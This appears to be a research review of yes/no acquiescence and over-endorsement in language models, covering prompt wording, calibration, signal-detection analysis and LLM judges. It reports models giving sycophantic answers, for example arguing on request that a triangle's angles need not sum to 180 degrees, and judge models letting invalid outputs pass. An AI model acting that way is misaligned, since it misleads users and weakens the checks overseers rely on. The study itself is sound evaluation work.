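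The other problem is with the disagreement wording, where "no" means choosing the first option. Braun nevertheless compared the number of "no" answers with how often models had chosen the second option in the neutral wording. This makes "no" answers seem to increase in four of the five models. But by the counts in the main table, all five answered "yes" to "Do you disagree?" more often than "no". Combined with the "Do you agree?" answers, these counts show four models leaning towards "yes" by 20 to 30 points and GPT-4o leaning towards "no" by about 2 points.

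Even that isn't certain, because the paper is inconsistent about which word the models gave. Its rule for reading the appendix swaps the "yes" and "no" counts for the disagreement wording. If the appendix is right, three models lean towards "no" and two towards "yes". The five models don't all lean towards "no" on either reading.

In German and Polish, Braun found large effects but no clear pattern. Llama 3.1 8B called 444 of the 755 German clauses void in the neutral wording and 34 in the yes/no wording. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 92% because only 37 clauses were labelled void, but a model that called every clause valid would have scored 95%. GPT-4o called more clauses void in the yes/no wording, 283 compared with 132, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 63%.

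### The trouble with "Don't you agree?"

In an earlier study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no consistent, human-like acquiescence across nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. They rewrote 176 neutral survey questions to invite agreement. For example, a question about whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the COVID-19 outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" They asked each version 50 times and compared how often the models chose the suggested answer.

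Tjuatja and colleagues also included a control that Braun's study lacks. They scrambled letters and added typos, which barely affect people's answers, and found that these changes shifted the models' answers as well. So if a model's answer shifts after rewording, the cause may be general instability rather than the invitation to agree.

Braun objected that "Wouldn't you agree?" and "Don't you agree?" are ambiguous, because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement. Such questions also hint at what the asker thinks, so a "yes" could reflect either acquiescence or sycophancy. In Braun's own experiment, all five models answered "yes" more often to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?"

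*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) shows how badly the ambiguity between agreement and a habit of saying yes can distort results. It tested 29 models on simple inferences with words like "might", "probably" and "certain". One item says that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether they are certain to be there. The right answer is "no", and a model that answers "yes" is overstating certainty.

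For some items, Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" These have the same literal meaning, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78% on the first wording and 21% on the second. This is probably because "Is it not correct that...?" sounds like "It's correct, isn't it?", so "yes" means "yes, it's correct". Scoring the answers that way raises 21% to 79%, almost the same as the score on the first wording. The model seems to have made much the same judgements both times, and the original scoring reversed the meaning of its answers to the second wording. That's why the opposite question about licence laws uses "fall short of" instead of "not".

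### Why the direction varies

Older models clearly tended to agree with statements on personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a standard questionnaire with 50 statements, scored from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates the opposite trait. For example, "I am introverted" is the reverse of "I am extraverted".

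To put both kinds on one scale, Sühr and colleagues subtracted each score on a reverse-keyed statement from 6. They then calculated:

agree bias = average score on ordinary statements − average flipped score on reverse-keyed statements

On a five-point scale, a consistent extravert might give "I am extraverted" a 4 and "I am introverted" a 2. Reverse-scoring the second statement turns the 2 into a 4, and subtracting that from the first score gives an agree bias of 4 − 4 = 0. A respondent who gives both statements a 4 has an agree bias of 4 − 2 = 2, and one who gives every statement a 5 has the maximum of 4. Adding the shares of "yes" to a question and its opposite applies the same idea to yes-or-no questions.

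The average among about a million people was close to zero. The models' values ranged from about 0.6 for GPT-4 to 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's value was higher than 89% of people's, which isn't unusual enough to be statistically significant. The other two were well outside the normal human range.

This is compatible with Braun's finding, even if we accept the conclusion as stated. The personality test used a graded scale and older models, and it had no text to check and no right answers, whereas Braun's models had to classify a passage with one word. There's no reason a bias on one task should carry over to the other.

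Bhatt and Ivanova provide more direct evidence in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, which tested the same 16 open models, from four families, on two sets of questions. In each set, the correct answers were split equally between "yes" and "no". On general-knowledge questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, all four families leaned towards "yes" when the prompt contained no examples. On questions about a situation described in the prompt, three of the four families leaned towards "no". Adding two worked examples to the prompt could also reverse the direction of the bias.

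Models given identical questions also differ in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no". Hasan and colleagues measured this by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no". They call the lower of the two accuracies the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

| | Overall accuracy | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Competence floor |
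|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 94% | 10% | 10% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 61% | 29% | 89% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 57% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 67% | 87% | 67% |

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. This is a useful warning about overall accuracy, but it makes the best models look worse than they are because the set includes the ambiguous "Does it not follow that...?", on which the average score was 29%. Without the negated questions, Gemma 4 31B's floor rises to 98% and Opus 4.7's to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stays at 65% because it accepted about a third of the invalid inferences even when the question was straightforward. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these scores are for immediate answers.

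Removing the negated questions barely changes the number of models above 50%, which rises from 9 to 10. Many of the weaker models therefore do have a strong lean, and negation isn't its main cause.

### Asking for support or for a challenge

Users sometimes ask for evidence for or against a position instead of asking a neutral question. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of such requests with the effect of just stating an opinion. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, including abortion, climate change and the angles of a triangle, and gave each one to six models ten times.

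Every prompt began with the user's belief. Half then asked the model to focus on evidence for or against that belief before asking a yes/no question about whether it was true. The other half asked only a yes/no question, about either the belief or its opposite. The prompts were paired so that a model with fixed views, or one that always answered "yes", would agree with the user half the time.

Users' stated beliefs had little effect on the answers. Depending on the topic, between 43% and 57% of answers matched the user's view. Asking the models to support or challenge the belief had a much larger effect, and 63% to 84% of answers went in the requested direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the request least often, at 59%, and Gemini 3 Pro most often, at 84%. More reasoning effort made no real difference.

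The effect was weaker on factual topics but didn't disappear. Three quarters of the answers about the angles of a triangle went in the requested direction. Some models denied that the angles add up to 180 degrees and justified this by citing curved surfaces, where the rule doesn't hold.

Adas and colleagues treat this as manipulation, but someone who asks for evidence against a view and then wants a one-word answer may seem to be asking for the conclusion of a one-sided case. The model could be following that instruction without having changed its assessment of the evidence. The result is equally misleading for an official who wants advice. It's safer to ask for the arguments on each side first, and then ask for a verdict in a separate conversation with neutral wording.

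### What calibration can remove

Calibration is another way to correct for a habit of saying "yes". Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Calibration then adjusts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to cancel a constant lean toward either answer.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses about 100 questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no". The tester averages the log probability that the model gives to "yes" across all the questions, then does the same for "no". The two averages should be equal because the set is balanced. For every new question, the tester subtracts each average from the log probability of the same word.

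Suppose the log-probability of "yes" is on average 1 higher than that of "no" on the balanced set. For a new claim, the gap is only 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of "yes". The model still leans towards "yes", but less than usual, so subtracting the average gap leaves −0.5, or a 38% chance of "yes", and the answer becomes "no".

Correcting for the lean can improve accuracy substantially when the lean is strong. On one set of reading questions, it raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 88%. The version trained to follow instructions had a smaller lean to begin with and improved only from 87% to 89%. But a correction is specific to the conditions in which it was measured. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction for a different model or prompt, it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. When they reused one for a different dataset, it did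 so in 22%.

Calibration moves the threshold for saying "yes" by the same amount for every claim, so it doesn't change how the model ranks them. If a model rates "licence laws increased birthweight" above a claim that the abstract does support, no constant correction will make it accept the supported claim and reject the overstated one. Over-endorsement that remains after calibration is therefore more likely to reflect errors in judging the evidence than a habit of saying yes.

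Calibration can even cause over-endorsement. Some methods estimate the bias from the model's average answer over whatever inputs it receives, instead of from labelled questions. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes such a correction and warns that it lowers accuracy when one answer is far more common than the other. If an official checks 100 claims of which 90 are unsupported, a good model will answer "no" most of the time. A correction that treats this as a bias will push the model towards accepting claims it had rightly rejected. The balanced set in RBCorr avoids this problem but requires labels.

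These corrections also need access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, a tester can average the verdicts across versions of the question or let the model answer in its own words. Huang had models state their decisions in free text, with no options to choose from, and used a second model as a judge to record each decision. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. The recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas on numerical scales.

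## Scoring the answers of thirteen models on science and policy claims

Wu and colleagues published both error rates for thirteen models on two of their verification tasks. In Task 16, the models checked one-sentence findings against passages from scientific papers. In Task 18, they checked policy implications against whole papers, after OpenAI's o3 had reversed the meaning of half of the implications. The table gives the published rates, with the number of errors in brackets. It lists the models from the one that leaned most towards acceptance on Task 16 to the one that leaned most towards rejection.

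| | Task 16: contradicted claims accepted | Task 16: supported claims rejected | Task 18: contradicted claims accepted | Task 18: supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.01% (76) | 1.87% (8) | 18.34% (64) | 2.85% (10) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.92% (25) | 2.34% (10) | 10.60% (37) | 0.85% (3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.13% (9) | 1.40% (6) | 8.31% (29) | 2.56% (9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95% (4) | 0.93% (4) | 4.01% (14) | 2.28% (8) |
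| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.95% (4) | 1.17% (5) | 2.29% (8) | 1.71% (6) |
| Grok 3 | 0.47% (2) | 2.34% (10) | 0.57% (2) | 2.56% (9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71% (3) | 5.37% (23) | 1.72% (6) | 3.42% (12) |
| Mistral Large | 0.95% (4) | 7.94% (34) | 2.58% (9) | 16.24% (57) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95% (4) | 10.05% (43) | 1.72% (6) | 3.99% (14) |
| GPT-4o | 0.24% (1) | 2.57% (11) | 0.29% (1) | 4.84% (17) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.24% (1) | 3.04% (13) | 0.29% (1) | 2.85% (10) |
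| Qwen3 8B | 0.24% (1) | 14.49% (62) | 1.43% (5) | 7.12% (25) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.00% (0) | 8.88% (38) | 0.86% (3) | 4.56% (16) |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accepted about 18% of the contradicted claims on both tasks. No other model accepted more than 11%. Eight of the thirteen models rejected supported claims more often than they accepted contradicted ones on both tasks. These eight include most of the larger models, but also Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B. In Task 16, Qwen3 8B accepted only one contradicted finding and rejected 62 supported ones.

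Wu and colleagues concluded that most advanced models don't over-endorse and that smaller ones do, naming Llama 3.3 70B, the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. The results on these two tasks support the first claim well. Support for the second is weaker, because Qwen3 8B doesn't fit the pattern and the case against Llama 3.3 70B rests on a few errors.

### Working out the number of errors

Wu and colleagues published percentages, so the counts in brackets are reconstructed from them. This is possible because very few fractions round to the published figures. For example, Gemma 3 12B's false positive rate on Task 16 is 5.92%, which is 25 errors out of 422 contradicted claims. With a total of 421 or 423, no whole number of errors would give that rate. The same reasoning gives 428 supported claims in Task 16, and 349 contradicted and 351 supported claims in Task 18. All 52 published rates fit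 these totals.

The totals are also plausible given how the team made the items. For Task 16, the team prompted o3 for five true and five false findings per paper, which would give 425 of each. Reviewers then corrected three labels. If all three findings had been labeled false but the passages supported them, the corrections would leave 428 true findings and 422 false ones.

The column headed "FPR / FNR" in the published table gives the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives, not the ratio of the two rates. For Gemma 3 12B on Task 18, the published figure is 12.33, which is 37 ÷ 3, while dividing the rates gives 12.40. The difference is small here because the two classes are almost the same size. In a test with many more supported claims than unsupported ones, a model would have more chances to make false negatives, so the ratio of counts would make it look more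 cautious than it is.

The counts also reproduce, to within 0.4 points, 23 of the 26 accuracy scores that Wu and colleagues report in a separate table. The exceptions are Llama 3.1 8B on both tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Task 18. Claude's errors imply an accuracy of 98.4%, but the reported figure is 93.4%, a difference of about 35 answers. Most likely, Claude gave neither label for those items, and they were counted as wrong in the accuracy score but left out of the error analysis. If all 35 were supported, Claude failed to accept about 13% of the supported implications instead of 3%. The same problem could raise Llama 3.1 8B's false negative rate on Task 18 from 3% to 10%, still well below its false positive rate.

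### What the ratio can and can't show

The ratio of false positives to false negatives is unstable for good models because they make few errors. Gemma 3 12B's ratio of 12.33 on Task 18 is the highest in the published table, but three more false negatives would have halved it. Llama 3.1 8B has a ratio of only 6.4 on the same task, even though it accepted 64 contradicted implications and Gemma accepted 37. Llama 3.3 70B's ratio of exactly 1.0 on Task 16 is weak evidence of balance because it comes from only 4 errors of each kind.

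A confidence interval shows how much of this could be luck. One way to get it is to calculate an exact binomial interval for the share of a model's errors that are false acceptances, then convert the ends of that interval into ratios. This table gives the resulting intervals for the four models that Wu and colleagues named as over-endorsing.

| | Task 16: false acceptances and false rejections | Ratio (95% interval) | Task 18: false acceptances and false rejections | Ratio (95% interval) |
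|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 and 8 | 9.5 (4.6 to 23) | 64 and 10 | 6.4 (3.3 to 14) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 and 10 | 2.5 (1.2 to 5.8) | 37 and 3 | 12.3 (3.9 to 63) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 and 6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 5.1) | 29 and 9 | 3.2 (1.5 to 7.7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 and 4 | 1.0 (0.2 to 5.4) | 14 and 8 | 1.8 (0.7 to 4.8) |

If the whole interval is above 1, the model probably leans towards acceptance. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B meet that standard on both tasks. Gemma 3 27B meets it only on policy implications, and Llama 3.3 70B doesn't meet it on either task.

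Wu and colleagues also describe DeepSeek-V3 as the one model whose behaviour differs between the tasks, because its ratio goes from 0.8 to 1.33. But those ratios come from 4 errors against 5 on the first task and 8 against 6 on the second, so there is no good evidence that DeepSeek-V3 leans either way on either task.

These intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the items were independent. Each paper in Task 16 contributes ten findings, and most implications in Task 18 appear alongside their own reversal. With 26 ratios, one or two would also seem lopsided by chance. Gemma 3 12B's result on Task 16 is the weakest of those that pass.

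For someone deciding whether to use a model, intervals for the error rates are more useful than the ratio. On findings like those in Task 16, Llama 3.1 8B's actual false positive rate is probably between 15% and 22%. On policy implications, Gemma 3 12B's is probably between 8% and 14%. An interval is also necessary when a model makes no errors. Qwen3 235B accepted none of the 422 contradicted findings, but that result is compatible with an actual rate of up to 0.7% (a one-sided 95% bound). *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by models that can use tools, reports bounds of this kind, including one of 0.58% for a model that made no such claims in 512 trials.

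### Separating leniency from ability

The error rates show how often a model accepts bad claims and how often it rejects good ones. They don't directly show whether it accepts bad claims because it can't distinguish them from good ones or because its threshold for accepting any claim is low. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these two explanations.

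The theory treats a model as if it gave each claim a score for how well supported it seems, then accepted every claim above some threshold. Supported claims get higher scores on average than unsupported ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

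d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)] ÷ 2

The hit rate is the share of supported claims that the model accepts, or one minus the false negative rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A higher d′ means the model is better at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. The value of c is negative for a lenient model and positive for a strict one.

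The sign of c depends on which answer the tester counts as a hit. In claim verification, a low c means that a model accepts many claims. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals and counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit, so a low c there means that a model refuses many requests.

Here is the calculation for two models of similar size on Task 16.

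| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| z(hit rate) | 2.08 | 1.06 |
| False positive rate | 18.0% | 0.24% |
| z(false positive rate) | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.6 | +0.9 |

As the error rates suggested, Llama is lenient and Qwen is strict. Qwen is also better at telling the claims apart, which the error rates did not make clear. Their accuracies are close, at about 90% for Llama and 93% for Qwen, because Qwen's strictness causes extra errors. The formulas predict that with both thresholds at the midpoint, accuracy would be about 93% for Llama and 97% for Qwen.

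Llama over-endorses partly because its threshold is low and partly because it is worse than Qwen at distinguishing supported findings from contradicted ones. If Llama's threshold rose until it accepted only 0.24% of the contradicted findings, as Qwen does, it would, according to the formulas, accept only about 57% of the supported findings, compared with Qwen's 86%.

The formulas fail for Qwen3 235B because its false positive rate is zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds a half to each count of acceptances and one to each total. With that correction, Qwen3 235B has a d′ of 4.4 and a c of 0.85, while Qwen3 8B has a d′ of 3.7 and a c of 0.82. So the larger model seems better at the task but about equally strict. The correction alone lowered Qwen3 8B's d′ from 3.9 to 3.7, which shows how much the estimate depends on a single false acceptance.

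These figures are also approximate because the simple formulas assume that the scores of supported and unsupported claims are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in all three models it tested, using 168,000 trials of factual judgement. The prediction that a stricter Llama would accept 57% of supported findings could therefore be far off, though the general comparison between the two models is more reliable.

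A model's c can change from one task to another, so it should not be treated as a fixed trait. Gemma 3 12B has almost the same d′ on both tasks (3.5 on Task 16 and 3.6 on Task 18), but its c falls from −0.2 to −0.6. The rise in its error ratio from 2.5 to 12.3 therefore reflects greater leniency towards policy implications, with no sign of reduced ability. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an experiment that manipulated models' response bias. c shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the threshold had room to move, while d′ shifted reliably in only three of them. The paper concludes that c is a property of the model and the prompt together.

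A prompt can have an extreme effect on how models judge claims. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a prompt cast six models as statistical reviewers and asked them to review a claim "for any statistical issues", and all six criticised every valid claim. Wu and colleagues used much milder instructions, but these also favour rejection because they tell the model to reject exaggerated claims as well as false ones. Some of the larger models' strictness may come from those instructions, and the same models might accept more claims under a looser prompt.

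### Do leading models accept plausible claims too easily?

Wu and colleagues reported these low false positive rates, but one statement in their discussion of common failures seems to contradict them. They wrote that leading models accept plausible-sounding claims too readily, which gives the models "high recall but poor precision". They added that models often accept overstated findings in Task 16 and struggle with subtly contradicted implications in Task 18.

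Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported. Both can be calculated from the error counts. On Task 16, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have a precision of at least 99.5% and a recall of 97% to 98%. DeepSeek-R1 has a precision of 99% and a recall of 90%. All four have higher precision than recall, which is the reverse of the pattern in the statement. Llama 3.1 8B does fit that pattern, with a precision of 85% and a recall of 98%, but it ranked last of the thirteen models on the overall benchmark.

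The totals probably don't hide a particular weakness for overstated claims in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Task 16 includes an unknown number of such claims, but GPT-4o wrongly accepted only one finding of any kind, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted four. Even if only a quarter of the 422 contradicted findings were overstatements, four acceptances would be less than 4% of them.

The part about Task 18 has little support either. GPT-4o accepted one reversed implication and Grok 3 accepted two, although reversed advice is a poor test of subtle contradictions.

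The statement could still be true of harder claims, such as those in Task 17 or in DeepSeek-R1's version of Task 16. Models scored much lower on both, but Wu and colleagues don't break down the errors. For Tasks 16 and 18 as published, the error table is better evidence than the statement, and it shows that most of the leading models of early 2025 were too strict rather than too lenient.

### Tests of newer models

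The thirteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and the closest comparable tests of newer models use different claims. Those tests measure the false positive rate under different names: "false entailment rate" in one study of legal claims, "false-verification rate" in a study of GPT-6 Astra, and "False Support Rate" in *EAVer* (2026), which describes a system for checking long answers.

The legal study, *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), gives the best reason to take the worry about plausible claims seriously. Demir and Canbaz assembled 3,396 short claims about decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. Half contradicted the decision, a quarter were supported by it, and a quarter added something plausible that it didn't contain, such as a precedent the court never cited. Seven models read each decision in full and answered "Supported", "Refuted" or "Not Found".

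| | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | All unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37% | 3.67% | 3.47% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% | 3.97% | about 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% | 4.36% | about 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.95% | 12.60% | 6.17% | about 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% | 8.96% | about 2% |
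| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% | 9.98% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% | 19.21% | about 11% |

All seven models lean towards acceptance. On average, they accepted 8% of the unsupported claims and failed to accept only 2.2% of the supported ones. Absent claims were the main problem. The models accepted an average of 15.4% of these, compared with 4.3% of contradicted claims. Invented precedents were the hardest kind to judge, and Llama 3.3 70B judged only 24% of them correctly.

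Two of these models also appear in the table from Wu and colleagues. Qwen3 235B accepted no contradicted findings in Task 16 and rejected 9% of the supported ones. An updated version accepted 6% of the unsupported legal claims and rejected about 1% of the supported ones. Llama 3.3 70B made 4 false acceptances among 422 findings but accepted nearly half of the absent legal claims. The prompt may explain some of this difference, because Demir and Canbaz used a minimal one without the strict instructions of Task 16. But a looser prompt should have raised acceptance of every kind of bad claim, and Llama still rejected more than 95% of the contradicted ones, so it apparently has a specific difficulty detecting that a claim is absent.

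Some of these errors are debatable. One absent claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never uses those words, but it cites section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. A model that accepted the claim used legal knowledge from outside the text. Most lawyers would probably find the description acceptable, but Demir and Canbaz count accepting it as a mistake. They noticed this pattern among the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, and it isn't clear how many of the other errors are similar.

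GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, leans the other way on a different set of claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared it with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability instead of text. Both judged 495 human-labelled claims from eleven existing datasets, with strict instructions to mark a claim unsupported if any important part was missing, contradicted, too broad or embellished. Astra still accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, or 14.1%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be between about 10% and 20%.

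Astra's false negative rate was 26.6%, calculated from other figures in the paper. Jev's published rates imply that it judged 395 claims correctly. Jev was right on 41 claims that Astra got wrong, and Astra was right on 34 that Jev got wrong, so Astra judged 388 correctly. Of those, 170 were unsupported claims that it rejected, and the other 218 were supported claims that it accepted. There were 297 supported claims in total, so Astra wrongly rejected 79.

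| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 198) | 28 (14.1%) | 46 (23.2%) |
| Supported claims rejected (of 297) | 79 (26.6%) | 54 (18.2%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Do Rosario and Atef point out that Astra and Jev make very different errors, although their headline accuracy scores are within 0.6 points of each other. In signal detection terms, the two are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but Astra has a higher threshold for calling a claim supported. The example also shows a problem with comparing error counts, which depend on the mix of claims in the test. This test has 1.5 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so Astra's ratio of false positives to false negatives is 0.35 by count but 0.53 by rate.

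Astra's error rates are far higher than GPT-4o's on Task 16, but the two tests differ in their claims, labels and prompts, so the gap doesn't mean that models have become worse at checking claims. Astra also hardly reasoned before answering. The main results use a low effort setting, at which 407 of the 495 answers involved no recorded reasoning. At high effort the false positive rate fell only to 13.1%, but the prompt still told the model not to include reasoning in its output. A prompt that asked it to work through the evidence might produce better answers.

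The strongest current models make few mistakes on some tests of this kind. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a shared task on verifying scientific claims, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the best single models. A system that combined them with other models reached 96.2% on the development set, and an audit traced most of the remaining errors to the benchmark itself. That score measures accuracy over pairs of claims, so it doesn't show whether the models lean toward accepting or rejecting claims.

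Capable models can also disagree sharply about how strict to be. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) describes three models checking claims for which an AI search engine had cited YouTube videos. Depending on the subject, GPT-5.2 judged 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast judged 3.7% to 6.5% unsupported. At least 60% of GPT-5.2's objections were that a claim overstated what the video showed. Those objections alone cover at least 7% of all the claims, more than either of the other models flagged in total. Either GPT-5.2 is too harsh on overstatement or the other two accept many overstated claims, and these figures don't show which.

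Over-endorsement can be much more severe when a model judges quality than when it checks a claim against a text. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise weak research proposals, using soundness scores from reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The models rated 67.2% of the low-scoring proposals from 2022 as sound. In some cases they had identified the weaknesses but seem to have given them too little weight.

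## Testing and correcting models that judge other models' work

Developers often use one model to check another's work, for example to grade a new model's answers or to decide whether an agent has finished a task. The judge is then assessing the claim "this output is correct". Unlike in claim verification, it often has no source text to check the claim against. It has to work out what a correct output would look like, so it can make the same mistake as the model that produced the output.

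Good models produce few bad outputs, so a judge can be too lenient and still have high accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, a judge that called every output valid would be right about 92% of the time, slightly more than the typical judge's 91%.

### Fourteen models judging feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues started with 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. In one example, the student had to swap the values of two variables but wrote "x, y = x, y", which changes nothing. Fourteen models wrote feedback on every program, and the same fourteen then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Each judge received the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results, and had to analyse the student's mistakes before giving a verdict.

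By the paper's counts, human experts labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 453 invalid, because the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist. Labelling the feedback from five of those six models took about 200 hours, which shows why people want to leave this work to a model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, and most judges caught less than 25%. But it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%, while most judges accepted more than 96%.

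The largest error in any judge's overall estimate came from strictness. One judge called only 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, when the true share was 92.8%. Even a judge that accepted everything would have overestimated that share by only 7.2 points. When most outputs are good, a lenient judge can therefore give a reasonable overall score and still be useless for deciding whether a particular output is wrong.

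### Letting a minority of judges veto an output

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps when each judge is usually right, but these judges were usually wrong on invalid feedback. If three judges each independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, a majority of them would catch only about 16%. Jain and colleagues' panel of fourteen caught 19.2% by majority vote.

A minority veto, which counted feedback as invalid if at least four of the fourteen judges rejected it, worked better than a majority vote. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimate of the valid share was within 2.8 percentage points of the true figure for all six models, compared with 4.8 points for the majority vote.

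The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts. Judges failed to give a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, often because they didn't follow the required format. The majority rule in effect counted each missing verdict as a vote against the feedback, and its largest error was 14.8 points until the researchers fixed most of the missing verdicts.

The veto is much less reliable for individual outputs. Its rates imply that, across all 5,973 labelled items, it would reject about 140 of the 453 invalid ones and accept the other 313. It would also reject about 250 valid ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. The overall estimate is accurate largely because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so it isn't a general rule.

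### Why larger juries add little

More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all fourteen judges. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, only about 2% would have got past all of them. The judges' errors were clearly not independent, and no voting rule can catch invalid feedback that every judge misses.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If K judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

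effective votes = K ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between its nine judges, making them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. About half of these shared errors came from wrongly answering "contradiction", so the errors weren't always lenient.

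Asking the same model several times can add little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from Qwen3 judges on one benchmark, which makes five answers worth barely more than one. For MiniMax judges, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71. Errors were still correlated when the judges were models from different developers.

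The gains from juries are correspondingly small. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time at a third of the cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no significant gain over the best single judge even with stronger models on the jury. It also examined 83 items on which Jev, the commercial model that do Rosario and Atef compared with GPT-6 Astra, was confidently wrong. The middle verdict of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of those items may be mislabeled, and a label is worth checking whenever every judge disagrees with it.

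*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small changes to texts and tested whether seven judge models responded. All seven were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. This shared weakness is especially relevant to overstatement, because a jury of these models could all agree that "will cut deaths" is as well supported as "may cut deaths".

### Correcting the total instead of the verdicts

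Another approach leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the overall share. A judge's "valid" verdicts include the valid outputs that it rightly accepts and the invalid ones that it wrongly accepts:

observed share = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Here g is the true share of valid outputs, TPR is the true positive rate (the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts), and TNR is the true negative rate. If a sample with human labels has shown what the two rates are, the equation can be solved for g:

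g = (observed share + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

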